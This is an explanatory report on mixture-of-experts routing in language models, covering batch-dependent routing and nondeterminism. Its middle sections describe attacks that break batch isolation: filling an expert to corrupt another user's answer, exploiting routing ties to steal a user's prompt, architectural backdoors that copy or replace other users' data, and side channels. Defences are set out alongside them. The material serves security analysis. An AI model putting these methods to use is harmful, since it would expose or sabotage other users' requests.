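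Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Expert Threshold Routing for Autoregressive Language Modeling* that the cutoff's variation between batches is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tokens. A pool 100 times larger therefore reduces the variation by a factor of about ten, so a token's routing depends less on the other requests in a large batch, but still depends on them.

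Expert-choice routing also conflicts with generating text one token at a time. Whether an expert takes the fifth token of a passage can depend on how the fiftieth token scores. In training, the whole passage is available, so this choice leaks information about later tokens that the model is supposed to predict. During generation, the fiftieth token doesn't exist yet. Pooling tokens from many sequences reduces the influence of each later token, but the tokens an expert takes then depend on which sequences share the pool.

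Sun and colleagues remove both problems by replacing the competition between tokens with a fixed threshold. During training, their method keeps a running average of each expert's past cutoffs. A token goes to an expert if its score for that expert is above the average, regardless of the other tokens' scores. In a model with 2.4 billion parameters, this gave a prediction loss of 2.620, compared with 2.687 for top-k routing.

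They also trained smaller models with ordinary expert-choice routing and then ran them with fixed thresholds. The loss was 2.910 when the experts had chosen from pools of about 2,000 tokens in training, and 2.843 with pools of about 512,000. The models trained on small pools had learned with noisy cutoffs, which the fixed thresholds did not match.

With fixed thresholds, the load on each expert varies from batch to batch. The experiments therefore kept a capacity limit to prevent the processors from running out of memory. Whenever an expert reached that limit, other tokens in the batch could again affect which experts a token got.

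Expert-choice routing doesn't conflict with text generation in diffusion language models, which fill in a whole text over several passes and so have every position available at once. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, it trained such models at 52.1 trillion operations per second per processor, about twice the speed of top-k routing without a limit. With expert-choice routing, one user's request can affect another's only if the server puts tokens from both in the same pool.

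### What current models and serving systems use

Top-k routing is dominant because it suits generating text one token at a time, according to *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026). The router needs only the current token, so it doesn't have to wait for future tokens or solve an assignment problem for the whole batch.

Zhang and colleagues list Mixtral, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen2.5 and Kimi K2 as models in which tokens choose experts. Qwen3 and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b also use top-k routing. Expert-choice routing, in which experts choose tokens, is easier to use in an encoder, the part of some models that reads the whole input before the model starts writing. *A Survey on Mixture of Experts in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a version of Google's T5 that uses expert-choice routing in the encoder and lets tokens choose experts in the decoder,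 which writes the output.

An operator can add a capacity limit to any model with top-k routing. Mixtral-8x7B has none by default, so Hayes and colleagues had to add one for their experiments. In *Opportunistic Expert Activation*, Oncescu, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3 with a single formula in which every selected expert runs. DeepSeek-V3, like Moonlight, balances its load with a bias. If that bias stays fixed in service, it affects a token the same way in every batch.

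vLLM and SGLang, two widely used open-source serving systems, can run these models with their ordinary top-k rule. Competition for places is therefore probably absent from a standard deployment, but to be sure one has to check the serving configuration as well as the model.

### The argument about GPT-4

GPT-4's answers to the same prompt varied even at a temperature of zero, where a language model always outputs its most probable next token and so should give the same answer. In August 2023 the developer Sherman Chann proposed an explanation in a blog post, *Non-determinism in GPT-4 is caused by Sparse MoE*.

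Chann took the idea from Puigcerver, Riquelme and colleagues (2023), whose paper *From Sparse to Soft Mixtures of Experts* is about a different kind of router. They point out that tokens from different sequences compete for places when a model with capacity limits routes them as one group. Repeating the whole batch then gives the same result, but the same sequence may get a different result in another batch. Their design, Soft MoE, avoids this competition by giving each expert weighted averages of all the tokens in a single sequence.

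If GPT-4 was a mixture-of-experts model with capacity limits, and OpenAI put several users' requests in one batch, users would see their answers vary for no visible reason. As evidence, Chann reported that answers to repeated requests varied substantially more from GPT-4, and possibly from some GPT-3.5 models, than from OpenAI's other models.

This result fits the explanation but is weak evidence for it. The models could also have differed in size and in the software that ran them. Rounding differences can also change which experts a token gets, so a mixture-of-experts model without a capacity limit might still vary more than an ordinary one. Users had reported the same problem in 2021 with Codex, OpenAI's earlier programming model. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* notes that output at temperature zero also varies when people run open models on their own hardware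 with vLLM or SGLang.

OpenAI never confirmed the explanation. Its technical report on GPT-4 left out the architecture, so outsiders couldn't check whether the model had experts or whether those experts had capacity limits in service. An OpenAI employee asked about the variation at a developer event was also puzzled, and suggested bugs or floating-point effects as possible causes.

A proper test would repeat one request with the same other requests in the batch, then with different ones. Customers of a hosted model can't run this test because they don't control the batch. *Non-Determinism of “Deterministic” LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments* (2025) had the same limitation. It tested five hosted models on eight tasks, ten times each, with settings that should have made them deterministic. Accuracy varied by up to 15% between runs, and the paper could only speculate about causes, such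 as the server packing several jobs together.

### Sharing experts to save time

When a model generates text for a moderate number of users, it spends much of its time fetching expert weights from memory. Once it has fetched an expert, using that expert for another token takes very little extra time. The time per layer therefore depends mainly on how many different experts the batch needs. If 16 tokens each picked 8 of 128 experts at random, the batch would need about 82 different experts.

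Batch-aware routing reduces that number by choosing a token's experts partly based on which experts the rest of the batch uses. The three methods below work on trained models without retraining. They are designed for generating new tokens, and the prompt can still go through ordinary top-k routing.

In **Opportunistic Expert Activation**, each token first keeps its k₀ highest-scoring experts, where k₀ is smaller than the usual k. The experts kept across all tokens form a shared pool. Each token then fills its remaining places with its highest-scoring experts from that pool.

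Suppose a model uses four experts per token, k₀ is 2, and a token's scores rank the experts in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8. Ordinary routing gives it experts 1 to 4. If it shares a batch with a token whose top two experts are 3 and 8, it gets 1, 2, 3 and 8. If the other token's top two are 5 and 6, the first token gets 1, 2, 5 and 6. Its scores are the same in both batches, but the two sets of experts share only 1 and 2, so the top-k overlap is 50%.

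Oncescu and colleagues say that the method guarantees every token a baseline that doesn't depend on the batch, but this holds only within one layer, for a given hidden vector. The method rescales the weights of the selected experts to add up to one, so other tokens in the batch can change the weights of even the guaranteed top k₀ experts. This changes the layer's output, so later routers receive a different vector and may select different top k₀ experts.

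*XShare* (Vankov, Ivkin and colleagues, 2026) adds up each expert's router scores over the whole batch to choose a shared pool of experts. The pool starts with each token's top one or two experts, then adds the experts with the highest totals, up to a set limit. Each token uses its k highest-scoring experts from the pool. An expert with moderate scores from many tokens can therefore displace a single token's third-highest-scoring expert.

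*BASE* (Abbasi, Shi and Kolouri, 2026) argues that router scores are a poor guide to what the batch would lose without an expert, because an expert with a high weight may produce a small output. For each token and expert, BASE multiplies the square of the router weight by a prediction of the output's squared length. It sums each expert's products over the batch and loads only the M experts with the highest totals. Each token then uses its best k experts among those M. No token is guaranteed a particular expert, so a token can lose even its first choice if that expert's products are low for the other tokens.

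| Method and setting | Model | Speed gained | Change in accuracy (points) | Own top experts guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunistic Expert Activation, k₀ = 3 | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 39% less time in expert layers | −1.6 to +0.7 on four benchmarks | 3 of 8 |
| Opportunistic Expert Activation, k₀ = 5 | Qwen3-235B-A22B | 15% less time in expert layers | −2.4 to 0.0 on four benchmarks | 5 of 8 |
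| XShare, top 1 plus a budget of 24 | gpt-oss-120b | 7–13% more tokens per second | −1.0 to −0.6 on three benchmarks | 1 of 4 |
| XShare, top 2 plus a budget of 12 | gpt-oss-120b | 6–7% more tokens per second | +0.1 to +2.5 on three benchmarks | 2 of 4 |
| BASE, M = 16 | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 60% more tokens per second | 0.0 on average over eight benchmarks | none |
| BASE, M = 10 | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 73% more tokens per second | −6.1 on average over eight benchmarks | none |

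All these tests used batches of up to 16 requests. The speed figures are not directly comparable because Oncescu and colleagues timed only the expert layers, while the other two teams measured the whole model's speed.

The results of Oncescu and colleagues support their claim of no statistically significant loss of accuracy for the smaller model, but not for the larger one, which fell from 68.5 to 66.1 on a coding benchmark, well outside the standard errors. BASE lost an average of 6.1 points at M = 10, but its score on one set of programming problems fell from 78.8 to 59.8, while its score on school mathematics rose slightly. Keeping only each token's first choice in the pool raised XShare's speed by about 50% but lowered its score on competition mathematics by 10.8 points.

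The BASE experiments also help to explain when a swapped expert matters. Abbasi and colleagues compared the outputs of experts that the router had selected for the same token and found them nearly perpendicular, with an average absolute cosine of only about 0.04. If two such outputs have similar lengths, replacing one with the other causes a larger error than leaving the expert out. On four benchmarks, replacing each missing expert with the most similar one available gave an average score of 27.5, compared with 74.2 for dropping it and 76.5 for using the token's own next-best experts. Because expert outputs in these models are not interchangeable, the small weights of low-ranked experts probably explain why swaps among them are harmless.

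### How much one request depends on its companions

None of the three teams measured how a request's output changes when only the other requests in the batch change. They report average accuracy, which can stay the same even when many individual answers change, so their results give only indirect evidence about this effect.

Opportunistic Expert Activation gives the clearest example. Each token gets its top k₀ experts and can also share experts chosen for other tokens in the batch. A request alone in its batch has no other tokens to share with, so it gets only its top k₀ experts. Oncescu and colleagues tested this top-k₀ rule on its own to measure how much sharing contributes. With k₀ = 3, Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 51.2 on competition mathematics without sharing and 80.0 with it. On the coding benchmark, it scored 37.4 without sharing and 61.2 with it. With this setting, a user could get much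 worse answers at a quiet hour than at a busy one. Oncescu and colleagues suggest raising k₀ for small batches to avoid this, but they leave the right values open.

Padding tokens can also change which experts a real token gets. SGLang sometimes pads a batch to a standard size with meaningless tokens, and Oncescu and colleagues noticed that a padding token activated more new experts than a real one would. Under their rule, those experts would join the pool and become available to real requests, so the researchers changed the configuration to avoid padding.

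Vankov and colleagues came closest to varying the other requests in a batch. They used speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together. In one experiment, each batch held four requests from four different benchmarks. With one XShare setting, accuracy on graduate-level science questions was 74.7% in these mixed batches, compared with 76.8% in the ordinary test. With another setting, accuracy on competition mathematics was higher in mixed batches, at 93.3% compared with 85.0%. The mathematics benchmark has only 30 questions, so each is worth 3.3 points, and differences like these may just be noise.

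Requests that differ from the rest of the batch are probably the most likely to lose experts they need. If fifteen requests ask for code and one asks for a translation from a rare language, the experts that the translation needs may have low totals across the batch. BASE could then leave them out, while the other two methods would keep each token's top few experts. Such requests are rare, so the loss would hardly change an average over benchmarks.

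Abbasi and colleagues varied the random seed and the batch size. When they repeated a run with the original seed, they got the same output for each item, which shows that batch-aware routing can be reproducible when the whole batch repeats.

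## Can one user disturb another user's routing or learn their prompt?

If tokens compete for experts, a user who controls the rest of the batch can take experts away from another user's request or work out what that user wrote. Researchers at Google DeepMind demonstrated both attacks in 2024. They first had to alter an open model to make its tokens compete, and they gave the attacker powers that an ordinary customer of a hosted model doesn't have.

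Both attacks break batch isolation, the property that each user's output depends only on that user's own input.

### Filling an expert that another user needs

Hayes and colleagues attacked a model with capacity limits. The attacker's requests fill an expert that the target needs, so the system drops the target's tokens there. This changes the layer's output and can change the target's routing in later layers.

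The attacker controls every other request in the batch, always puts the target last and sees the model's output scores. The scores for the target's answer also guided the search for harmful requests. A real attacker would therefore probably have to know the target's prompt and test the attack on a copy of it first.

The target was the prompt "Solve the following equation: 1+1=", in a batch of eight requests of 12 tokens each. The model was Mixtral-8x7B with an added limit of 38 tokens per expert. At the start, one expert was full, with 37 of the attacker's tokens and one of the target's. The search repeatedly changed some of the attacker's tokens at random and kept the changes that helped. By step 60, the attacker's tokens filled all 38 places, and the model's most likely answer had changed from 2 to 1.

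This answer was easy to change because the model had given 2 a probability of only 25.9%, compared with about 20% for 1. The same hostile requests also caused an error on one of two other addition prompts. Hayes and colleagues used a base model, which has no training in following instructions, and didn't test the instruction-tuned models that most people use.

The attack worked when each expert had room for 20% or 40% of the batch's tokens, and failed at 50%, 60%, 80% and 100%. Only the failure at 100% is guaranteed, because every expert then has room for every token. At 50%, an expert has room for 48 tokens and the attacker has 84, so the right tokens could still fill it, but the random search didn't find any that did. Hayes and colleagues expect that better search methods would be much more efficient.

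The attack also failed when the target came first in the batch, and it failed on unmodified Mixtral, which has no capacity limit.

During generation, an expert may have room for only one token, so a single token ahead of the target is enough to keep the target from reaching that expert. But a limit that tight would drop many tokens even without an attacker, so an operator has good reason to avoid it.

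### Learning a prompt from a tie

In *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts*, Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) used competition between tokens to read another user's message. Their attack needs expert-choice routing, in which each expert takes the highest-scoring tokens from the whole batch. A hidden token from the victim's message and the attacker's guess at that token can then compete for an expert's last place.

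| Score of the guess | Who gets the place if the guess comes first | Who gets the place if the hidden token comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Higher than the hidden token's | The guess | The guess |
| Lower than the hidden token's | The hidden token | The hidden token |
| Equal | The guess | The hidden token |

The order matters only if the scores are equal. The attacker can therefore run the batch twice, with the two messages in opposite orders, and check from the model's output whether the guess kept its place each time. If it kept its place only when it came first, the two tokens tied and the guess was probably right.

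Two tokens tie when the router receives the same vector for both. Because Mixtral uses causal attention, a token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it. An attacker who knows that a message starts with "ca" can put "ca" before each guess at the third letter, and the correct guess will tie with the letter in the message. Repeating this recovers the message one token at a time. An attacker who already suspects a whole message can check it with two queries by testing only its last token.

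The attack fully recovered 996 of 1,000 messages, but under very favourable conditions. Each message was a common English word of at most 11 letters, with one token per letter, and the attacker had to choose between only 27 characters. The model consisted of the first two layers of Mixtral-8x7B, with expert-choice routing in place of its own. The researchers also rounded some of its numbers to five digits to make ties occur. (The main text describes rounding the router weights, while an appendix describes rounding the outputs of attention.)

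| | Filling an expert | Exploiting a tie |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker achieves | A wrong answer for another user | A copy of another user's message |
| Model | Mixtral-8x7B with a capacity limit added | Two layers of Mixtral-8x7B with expert-choice routing added |
| Batch | 8 requests, 7 of them the attacker's | 32 requests, 31 of them the attacker's |
| Control of the order | Target always last | Attacker swaps the order between runs |
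| Access to the model | Output scores | Output scores and a local copy of the model |

In this setting, the attack needed up to about 100 queries per letter on average, and the number grows in proportion to vocabulary size. With Mixtral's full vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, it would take roughly 120,000 queries per token, unless a language model suggested likely guesses first. The victim's prompt also has to be in the batch for every query, but a real user normally sends a prompt once.

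The attacker also uses the local copy to work out which experts processed the guess. In general, this means comparing every possible combination of experts. There are 2^16, or 65,536, combinations for two layers of eight experts, and 2^256, or about 10^77, for all 32 layers of Mixtral. Yona and colleagues shortened the search by considering only combinations close to an estimated one, but their method still doesn't scale beyond two layers. They say the attack is currently infeasible against real systems, though they expect later work to make it more efficient.

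Expert-choice routing mainly suits diffusion language models. In these models each token also attends to later tokens, so its vector depends on the part of the message that the attacker doesn't know yet. Guessing the message one letter at a time would therefore probably fail, but checking a complete guess might still work.

### Backdoors that break isolation on purpose

*Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (Küchler, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) assumes a different kind of attacker, who can change a model's structure before an operator deploys it, for example by uploading an altered copy to a public model library. The altered model works normally until a request contains a secret trigger. It then copies data between positions in the batch, which lets the attacker receive another user's output or replace it.

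Copying works every time in any model, with or without experts. Stealing the victim's input is less certain because the attacker has to make the model repeat the prompt. With the best choice of layer, this worked 88–100% of the time in three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters.

The 2024 attacks exploit a side effect of routing rules that designers chose for efficiency, while an attacker adds these backdoors deliberately to create a leak. The backdoors' high success rates show that an operator can't assume a model from an untrusted source keeps users isolated from one another, but they aren't evidence that a mixture-of-experts model without a backdoor leaks.

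Küchler and colleagues wrote a program that finds such leaks by tracing which users' inputs can affect which outputs. They ran it on 1,680 public model files. It proved 361 free of leaks between requests, for the input sizes tested, and found leaks in 269. It reached neither result for the other 1,050. The program can't yet handle models in which the sizes of intermediate arrays depend on the data. That probably excludes many mixture-of-experts models, because the number of tokens per expert varies with the text.

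Two newer backdoors use routing. *Capacity Overflow* (2026) describes one for image models that stays dormant in small batches and activates when large batches overflow the experts' capacity, so a safety check with only a few requests would miss it. In *Trigger the Straggler* (2026), a planted trigger sends 94.5% of expert assignments to experts the attacker chose. On a Mixtral model spread over four processors, the 99th-percentile wait for the first word rose by 43%, and throughput fell by 14%.

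### Tests on services in use

No published work seems to have tested either 2024 attack on a deployed service. The closest evidence comes from attacks that delay other users or read their data in other ways.

Repetitive prompts that overload a few experts can delay other users' answers without changing their routing, even when there is no capacity limit or backdoor. When such prompts from Huang and colleagues made up half of the batch on an eight-processor system, the wait for the first word rose by 7–65%, depending on the model.

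Huang and colleagues also sent repetitive prompts to eight commercially hosted models. By a conservative estimate, the first word took 1.5 to 4.7 times as long to arrive as it did for ordinary prompts of the same length. To avoid disrupting the services, they sent few requests and measured only their own delays, so the test doesn't show how much such prompts would delay other customers. The providers' hardware and software are also unknown, and uneven routing may not explain the whole delay.

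An attacker may be able to learn about another user's prompt by observing the routing without changing it. *MoEcho* (2025) describes an attacker who uses traces that the computation leaves in shared hardware to estimate how many tokens each expert received. A classifier then uses these estimates to guess which of 116 common illnesses a user asked about. *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2026) recommends treating records of expert choices as sensitive data, because an attacker can use them to recover text. It does not cover how an attacker would obtain these records, so it does not demonstrate a practical attack on a deployed service.

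Information can also leak between users in the same batch when the model has no experts. In *Quantamination*, Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) found an exception to Yona and colleagues' statement that one user's data essentially cannot affect another's output in an ordinary dense model. To save memory and time, some serving systems round a model's intermediate values to 8 bits, using one scale for the whole batch. The largest and smallest values in the batch set this scale, so one user's text can slightly change how the system rounds another user's values.

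The attacker compared these small changes with those that candidate tokens would cause, and recovered 99.6–100% of hidden tokens in the runs that finished within four hours. These tests used batches of two requests and very small models, with 1 to 135 million parameters. Foerster and colleagues didn't attack a deployed service. When they sent one prompt 20 times to a hosted Llama model at temperature zero, the output probabilities varied between runs, which could hide the changes the attacker needs to measure.

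One of vLLM's 8-bit modes uses a scale shared across tokens by default, and SGLang offers this as an option. Rounding with a shared scale caused all 269 leaks that Küchler and colleagues found. Using a separate scale for each token removes this leak completely and is already standard in many serving systems. To isolate users in a batch from each other, an operator therefore has to check the number format as well as the routing rule.

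### What each defence costs

**Removing the capacity limit** rules out the attack by Hayes and colleagues, but in the "1+1=" test each expert would then need room for 96 tokens instead of 38. It also leaves the system open to the delays that Huang and colleagues caused. *Capacity-Aware Inference* (2025) restores limits to reduce such delays, and reports that dropping 12% of overloaded tokens made an instruction-tuned Mixtral 85% faster. With a single limit for the whole batch, an operator has to choose between letting a hostile request slow other requests down and letting it use up the expert capacity they need.

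The attack succeeded when each expert had a capacity of 38 places and first failed at 48, about a quarter more. The larger capacity needs only a modest amount of extra memory and computation, but the result comes from a weak search against one short prompt, so it doesn't establish a safe level.

Shuffling the order of requests in a batch takes almost no time, and it stopped the attack by Hayes and colleagues in their test. It should also disrupt the tie attack, which compares two runs in a known order. But in a batch of eight, each request still comes last one time in eight, so an attacker who doesn't care which user suffers may sometimes succeed. Shuffling also makes results harder to reproduce, because the same requests can get different experts each time.

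Hayes and colleagues suggest running sensitive requests twice in different orders and checking whether the answers differ much, which doubles the computation. Drawing each token's experts at random, according to the router's probabilities, also stopped the attack. However, every answer then depends partly on chance, and the researchers didn't measure the effect on quality.

Yona and colleagues recommend keeping different users' data independent within a batch. One way to do this is to give each user a separate routing pool, with its own share of every expert's capacity. Hostile tokens could then crowd out only the attacker's own tokens. No one seems to have published a measurement of the downside, but the earlier example gives some idea of it.

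With 12 tokens per user, two of eight experts per token and capacity set at 1.6 times an even share, a separate pool for each user would have five places at every expert. Eight users would need 40 places per expert, almost the same as the 38 in the shared pool. But small pools fill up more easily. If tokens picked experts at random, a given expert would run out of places for about 5% of users, whereas the shared pool would overflow in fewer than one batch in a thousand. Separate pools would therefore drop more of everyone's tokens, even when nobody is attacking.

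During generation, each user has only one token per step, so separate pools need one place per user at every expert, which is the same as having no limit. Expert-choice routing would lose its purpose, because each expert would have only one token from each user to choose from.

### Does batch-aware routing reopen the channel?

Batch-aware routing saves time by letting the experts chosen for one request depend on the other requests in the batch, so separate pools would remove the saving. In principle, this dependence gives an attacker a new way to disturb other users, and the possible damage depends on the method.

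In Oncescu and colleagues' method, Opportunistic Expert Activation, an attacker can't take away a token's few highest-scoring experts, at least within one layer. But the attacker could shrink the shared pool by filling the batch with requests that are all routed to the same few experts. The victim's token would then get poorly suited experts in its remaining places, or none. Oncescu and colleagues criticize an older method, Lynx, for dropping the least popular experts in the batch, since one of them may be critical to a single token. An attacker could cause such an expert to be dropped by making other experts more popular.

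BASE, the method of Abbasi and colleagues, does not guarantee a token any of the experts that the router picks for it. Suppose it loads 16 experts for a batch of 16 requests, 15 of them controlled by an attacker. With eight experts per token, the router makes 120 picks in each layer for the attacker's tokens, an average of 7.5 for each loaded expert. The experts picked for those tokens would usually outrank the ones that only the victim's token needs, although the victim's first choice might still be loaded if its weight were very large. BASE would give the victim's token other loaded experts but keep their original low weights, so the layer would contribute little to that token.

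Such an attack would be hard to carry out. These methods apply to newly generated tokens, which the attacker can influence only through the prompt, and the attacker would have to steer the routing in many layers at once.

Information could also leak from the victim to the attacker. If an attacker's token gets a low-ranked expert only when another request brings that expert into the pool, the attacker's output depends partly on which experts the victim's token needs, and those experts can reveal a lot about the text. The leak would mainly expose the victim's answer, because the prompt can still go through ordinary routing, but answers often repeat parts of the prompt. Ordinary variation between runs might hide the signal, as it might for Foerster and colleagues. Nobody seems to have published an attack on batch-aware routing, or a test that rules one out.

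## Why can outputs differ between runs when tokens do not compete for experts?

Under plain top-k routing, other requests cannot displace a token from its expert, but the same prompt can still be routed to different experts on two runs. Rounding makes the result of a long sum depend slightly on the order of the additions, and serving software changes that order with the batch size. The resulting differences can change which expert a token is sent to when two experts have nearly equal scores.

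### How the order of addition changes

The bfloat16 format keeps only eight significant binary digits, so between 256 and 512 it can represent only even numbers. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which rounds back to 256, and adding a second 1 does the same. But adding the two 1s first gives 256 + 2 = 258, which the format can represent. Hardware usually keeps a more precise running total and rounds to 16 bits only at the end, which makes such errors much smaller but doesn't remove them.

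A server that processes exactly the same batch again produces exactly the same output, because the operations that a language model normally uses to generate text add numbers in a fixed order. Thinking Machines showed this in September 2025. Repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times, for example, gave exactly the same bits every time. The finding contradicted a common explanation for varying outputs, which was that the many cores of a graphics processor finish, and therefore add their results, in an unpredictable order.

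The order of additions changes when the batch size changes. Each operation runs as a kernel, a small program for the graphics processor that divides its work according to the batch size. With many requests, each core can compute whole sums by itself. With few requests, some cores would be idle, so the kernel may split each long sum into pieces, give them to different cores and add the partial results. A sum of 4,096 numbers might be computed as one running total on a busy server and as four partial totals of 1,024 numbers each on a quiet one. Thinking Machines identified normalization, matrix multiplication and attention as the three operations where this matters.

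A kernel is batch-invariant if it gives a request the same result, bit for bit, whatever else is in the batch. Ordinary kernels are not, so a request's result can change with how busy the server is. Users can't see or control that load, so the variation looks random to them.

A mixture-of-experts layer can also change the order of additions. Each expert multiplies its weights by all the tokens it receives, and the number of tokens depends on what the other requests contain. An expert may receive 3 tokens from one batch and 40 from another of the same size, and its kernel may add in a different order for each.

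Thinking Machines gave Qwen3-235B-A22B, a mixture-of-experts model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It gave 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical. Changing the kernels would not have removed competition for expert capacity, so that competition apparently played no part here. The test didn't record which experts ran, so we don't know how many of the 80 answers involved a routing flip.

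Some batch sizes happen to cause no variation. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) ran Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model without experts, on the same texts alone and in batches, and tracked the gap between the scores of the two most likely next tokens. With texts of 384 tokens, the gap changed at about 54% of positions in batches of 8 or 16, but at none in batches of 32. With texts of 512 tokens, it did not change at any of these batch sizes, so a team that tested only texts of that length would wrongly conclude that its system was batch-invariant.

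### From a rounding error to a different word

In the earlier near-tie example, the eighth and ninth experts had scores of 2.30 and 2.28, which are one step apart in bfloat16. If rounding error lowers the eighth expert's score by one step, the two experts tie, and the choice depends on how the software breaks ties. If rounding error also raises the ninth expert's score by one step, the ninth expert replaces the eighth.

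*From Expert Reduction to Behavioral Divergence* (Zhu, 2026) traces a chain like this through DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 43 layers and selects six experts per token in each layer. Zhu ran the prompt "why the sheep" twice, once normally and once with the experts' outputs added in a different order and with coarser rounding.

1. In layer 2, the two runs produced slightly different outputs. The largest difference in any coordinate was 0.038.
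2. In layer 3, this moved the router's scores by up to 0.014. The normal run's routing margin was only 0.003, and expert 143 replaced expert 225.
3. By the end of the model, the scores for the next word had moved by up to 0.63, but the same word still came first.
4. The first four generated tokens were the same in both runs. The fifth was different, so one run continued "are not in the fold" and the other "are not in the pen".

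The arithmetic was altered in every layer, so the change of expert in layer 3 may not have caused the change of word. To find out, Zhu would have had to repeat the altered run while forcing the model to use the original experts.

The delay in the last step occurs because a model stores numbers from earlier tokens for its attention layers. These numbers can differ between two runs that have produced the same text so far, and the differences can make the runs diverge later. In a related test that changed the arithmetic in only one layer, both runs produced the same next token, but 131,444 of the 5.9 million stored numbers differed. Zhu then added exactly these differences to the stored numbers of a normal run. Over the next seven tokens, that run made the same 301 routing decisions as the altered run and produced the same text.

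### How often experts differ between two systems

The most direct measurement of routing flips compares two programs that run the same model. Reinforcement learning often uses one program to generate text and another to train on it. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared two such programs in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*. They had Qwen3-30B-A3B answer 2,048 mathematics problems in SGLang, then ran the same text through Megatron, a training program, with the same weights. They compared the experts chosen for every token in every layer.

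About 10% of routing decisions differed. If each of these swapped one expert out of eight, the average top-k overlap would be almost 99%. But each token passes through 48 routers, and on average about 6 of them selected different experts. As a result, 94% of tokens got a different expert in at least one layer.

These flips are not spread evenly. If each of the 48 routers disagreed independently with probability 6/48, all of them would agree for

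(1 − 6/48)⁴⁸ ≈ 0.2%

of tokens. In fact they agreed for 6%, more than 30 times as many. Using the 10% figure instead of 6 in 48 raises the prediction only to 0.6%. Flips must therefore cluster, with some tokens escaping them entirely and others having more than their share.

Two likely reasons are that some tokens may have thin margins in many layers and that flips in early layers can cause more flips in later ones. The counts alone can't show how much each contributes.

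The flips also affected the model's predictions. Ma and colleagues measured a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.0015 between the two programs' probabilities for the generated tokens. When they forced Megatron to use the experts that SGLang had chosen, the divergence fell to 0.00075, so changed experts accounted for about half of it. This fits Felicio's finding that routing accounts for a larger share of changed tokens when other errors are small.

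Two programs can use different kernels for every operation, so 10% is probably higher than the flip rate from changing the batch size within one program. But a similar rate can occur when part of a model moves to a different processor. *IsoMoE* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied systems that run some experts on the graphics processor and the rest on the computer's main processor. The two processors round differently, and the split often depends on how much graphics memory is free at startup.

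In one test, Qwen3-30B-A3B was run on 56 mathematics problems using the program llama.cpp. Moving the experts of 12 layers to the graphics processor left only 5 of the 56 outputs unchanged. Restarting the program with the original placement reproduced all 56 exactly. In another test, 13 of 16 outputs changed when an unrelated idle program occupied 4 GiB of graphics memory.

To measure how rounding errors affect routing, Gu and colleagues added differences of that size to 87 of the 128 experts in each layer. This changed the selected experts in 15.8% of routing decisions, mostly where experts' scores were nearly tied.

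### Adding six experts in 720 orders

A mixture-of-experts layer ends by summing the outputs of the selected experts, and the result can also depend on the order in which they are added. Six outputs can be added in 6! = 720 orders, and Zhu tested them all. Zhu changed the order in only one layer, for one token of "why the sheep", and kept the selected experts, their outputs and their weights fixed.

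When Zhu rounded the running total to 16 bits after every addition, all 720 orders of adding the experts' outputs gave different layer outputs, but the model generated only 10 different eight-token continuations. When Zhu also rounded each expert's output to 16 bits before adding it, swapping the first two experts no longer changed the result. This left 360 distinct layer outputs, which led to 11 different continuations.

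The texts could differ in meaning as well as wording. For a Chinese prompt meaning "a friend called yesterday", 202 of the 360 results led to a story about layoffs at the friend's company and 113 to one about hiring. These counts don't measure how likely each story is, because a real system wouldn't pick at random from all 720 orders.

Zhu then applied random orders in every layer, 64 times for each of three prompts, and compared the runs with one that used a fixed order and the same rounding.

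| Precision of each expert's output | Precision of the running total | Runs with different experts | Runs with different text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 16 bits | 192 of 192 | 114 of 192 |
| 32 bits | 16 bits | 192 of 192 | 123 of 192 |
| 32 bits | 32 bits | 192 of 192 | 115 of 192 |
| 16 bits | 32 bits | 0 of 192 | 0 of 192 |

The most precise version varied while a less precise one didn't, probably because of rounding. A 16-bit output has 8 significant binary digits and a 32-bit total has room for 24, so six such outputs can usually be added without rounding, in which case the order doesn't matter. Outputs with 32 bits already fill the available digits, so almost every addition has to round, and the order can change the total.

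The software normally uses the stable combination in the last row for this model. The study therefore shows that the order of adding the experts' outputs can change which experts are chosen later and the resulting text, but it doesn't show that this happens in normal use. It could happen on hardware that adds the outputs in whatever order they arrive and rounds the total to 16 bits after each addition.

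### Are sparse models more sensitive than dense ones?

Dense models, which have no experts, also vary between runs. In one test by Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, batching changed the most likely next token at 62 of 32,640 positions. All 62 were near-ties, with a gap of less than 0.05 between the top two candidates, though only 4.3% of all positions had a gap that small. Choosing the most likely token is a top-1 selection, so it can flip for the same reason as a router's choice. A mixture-of-experts model makes many more such selections for each token, so it seems natural to expect more variation from it.

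Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, tested this with one prompt in five settings: alone, in batches of 8, 32 and 128 identical prompts, and among 128 mixed prompts. Verma ran all five settings five times for each model.

| Model | Type | Different outputs across the settings |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Dense | 1 |
| Qwen3-14B | Dense | 2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Mixture of experts | 2 |
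| gpt-oss-20b | Mixture of experts | 3.8 on average |

The mixture-of-experts models varied at least as much as the dense ones, but this is weak evidence that experts were the reason. The models also differ in size and training, and Verma didn't record which experts ran. Qwen3-30B-A3B also varied no more than the dense Qwen3-14B. An earlier single run had given 2 outputs for Qwen3-8B and 4 for Qwen3-30B-A3B, but Verma's repeat of the test did not reproduce those numbers.

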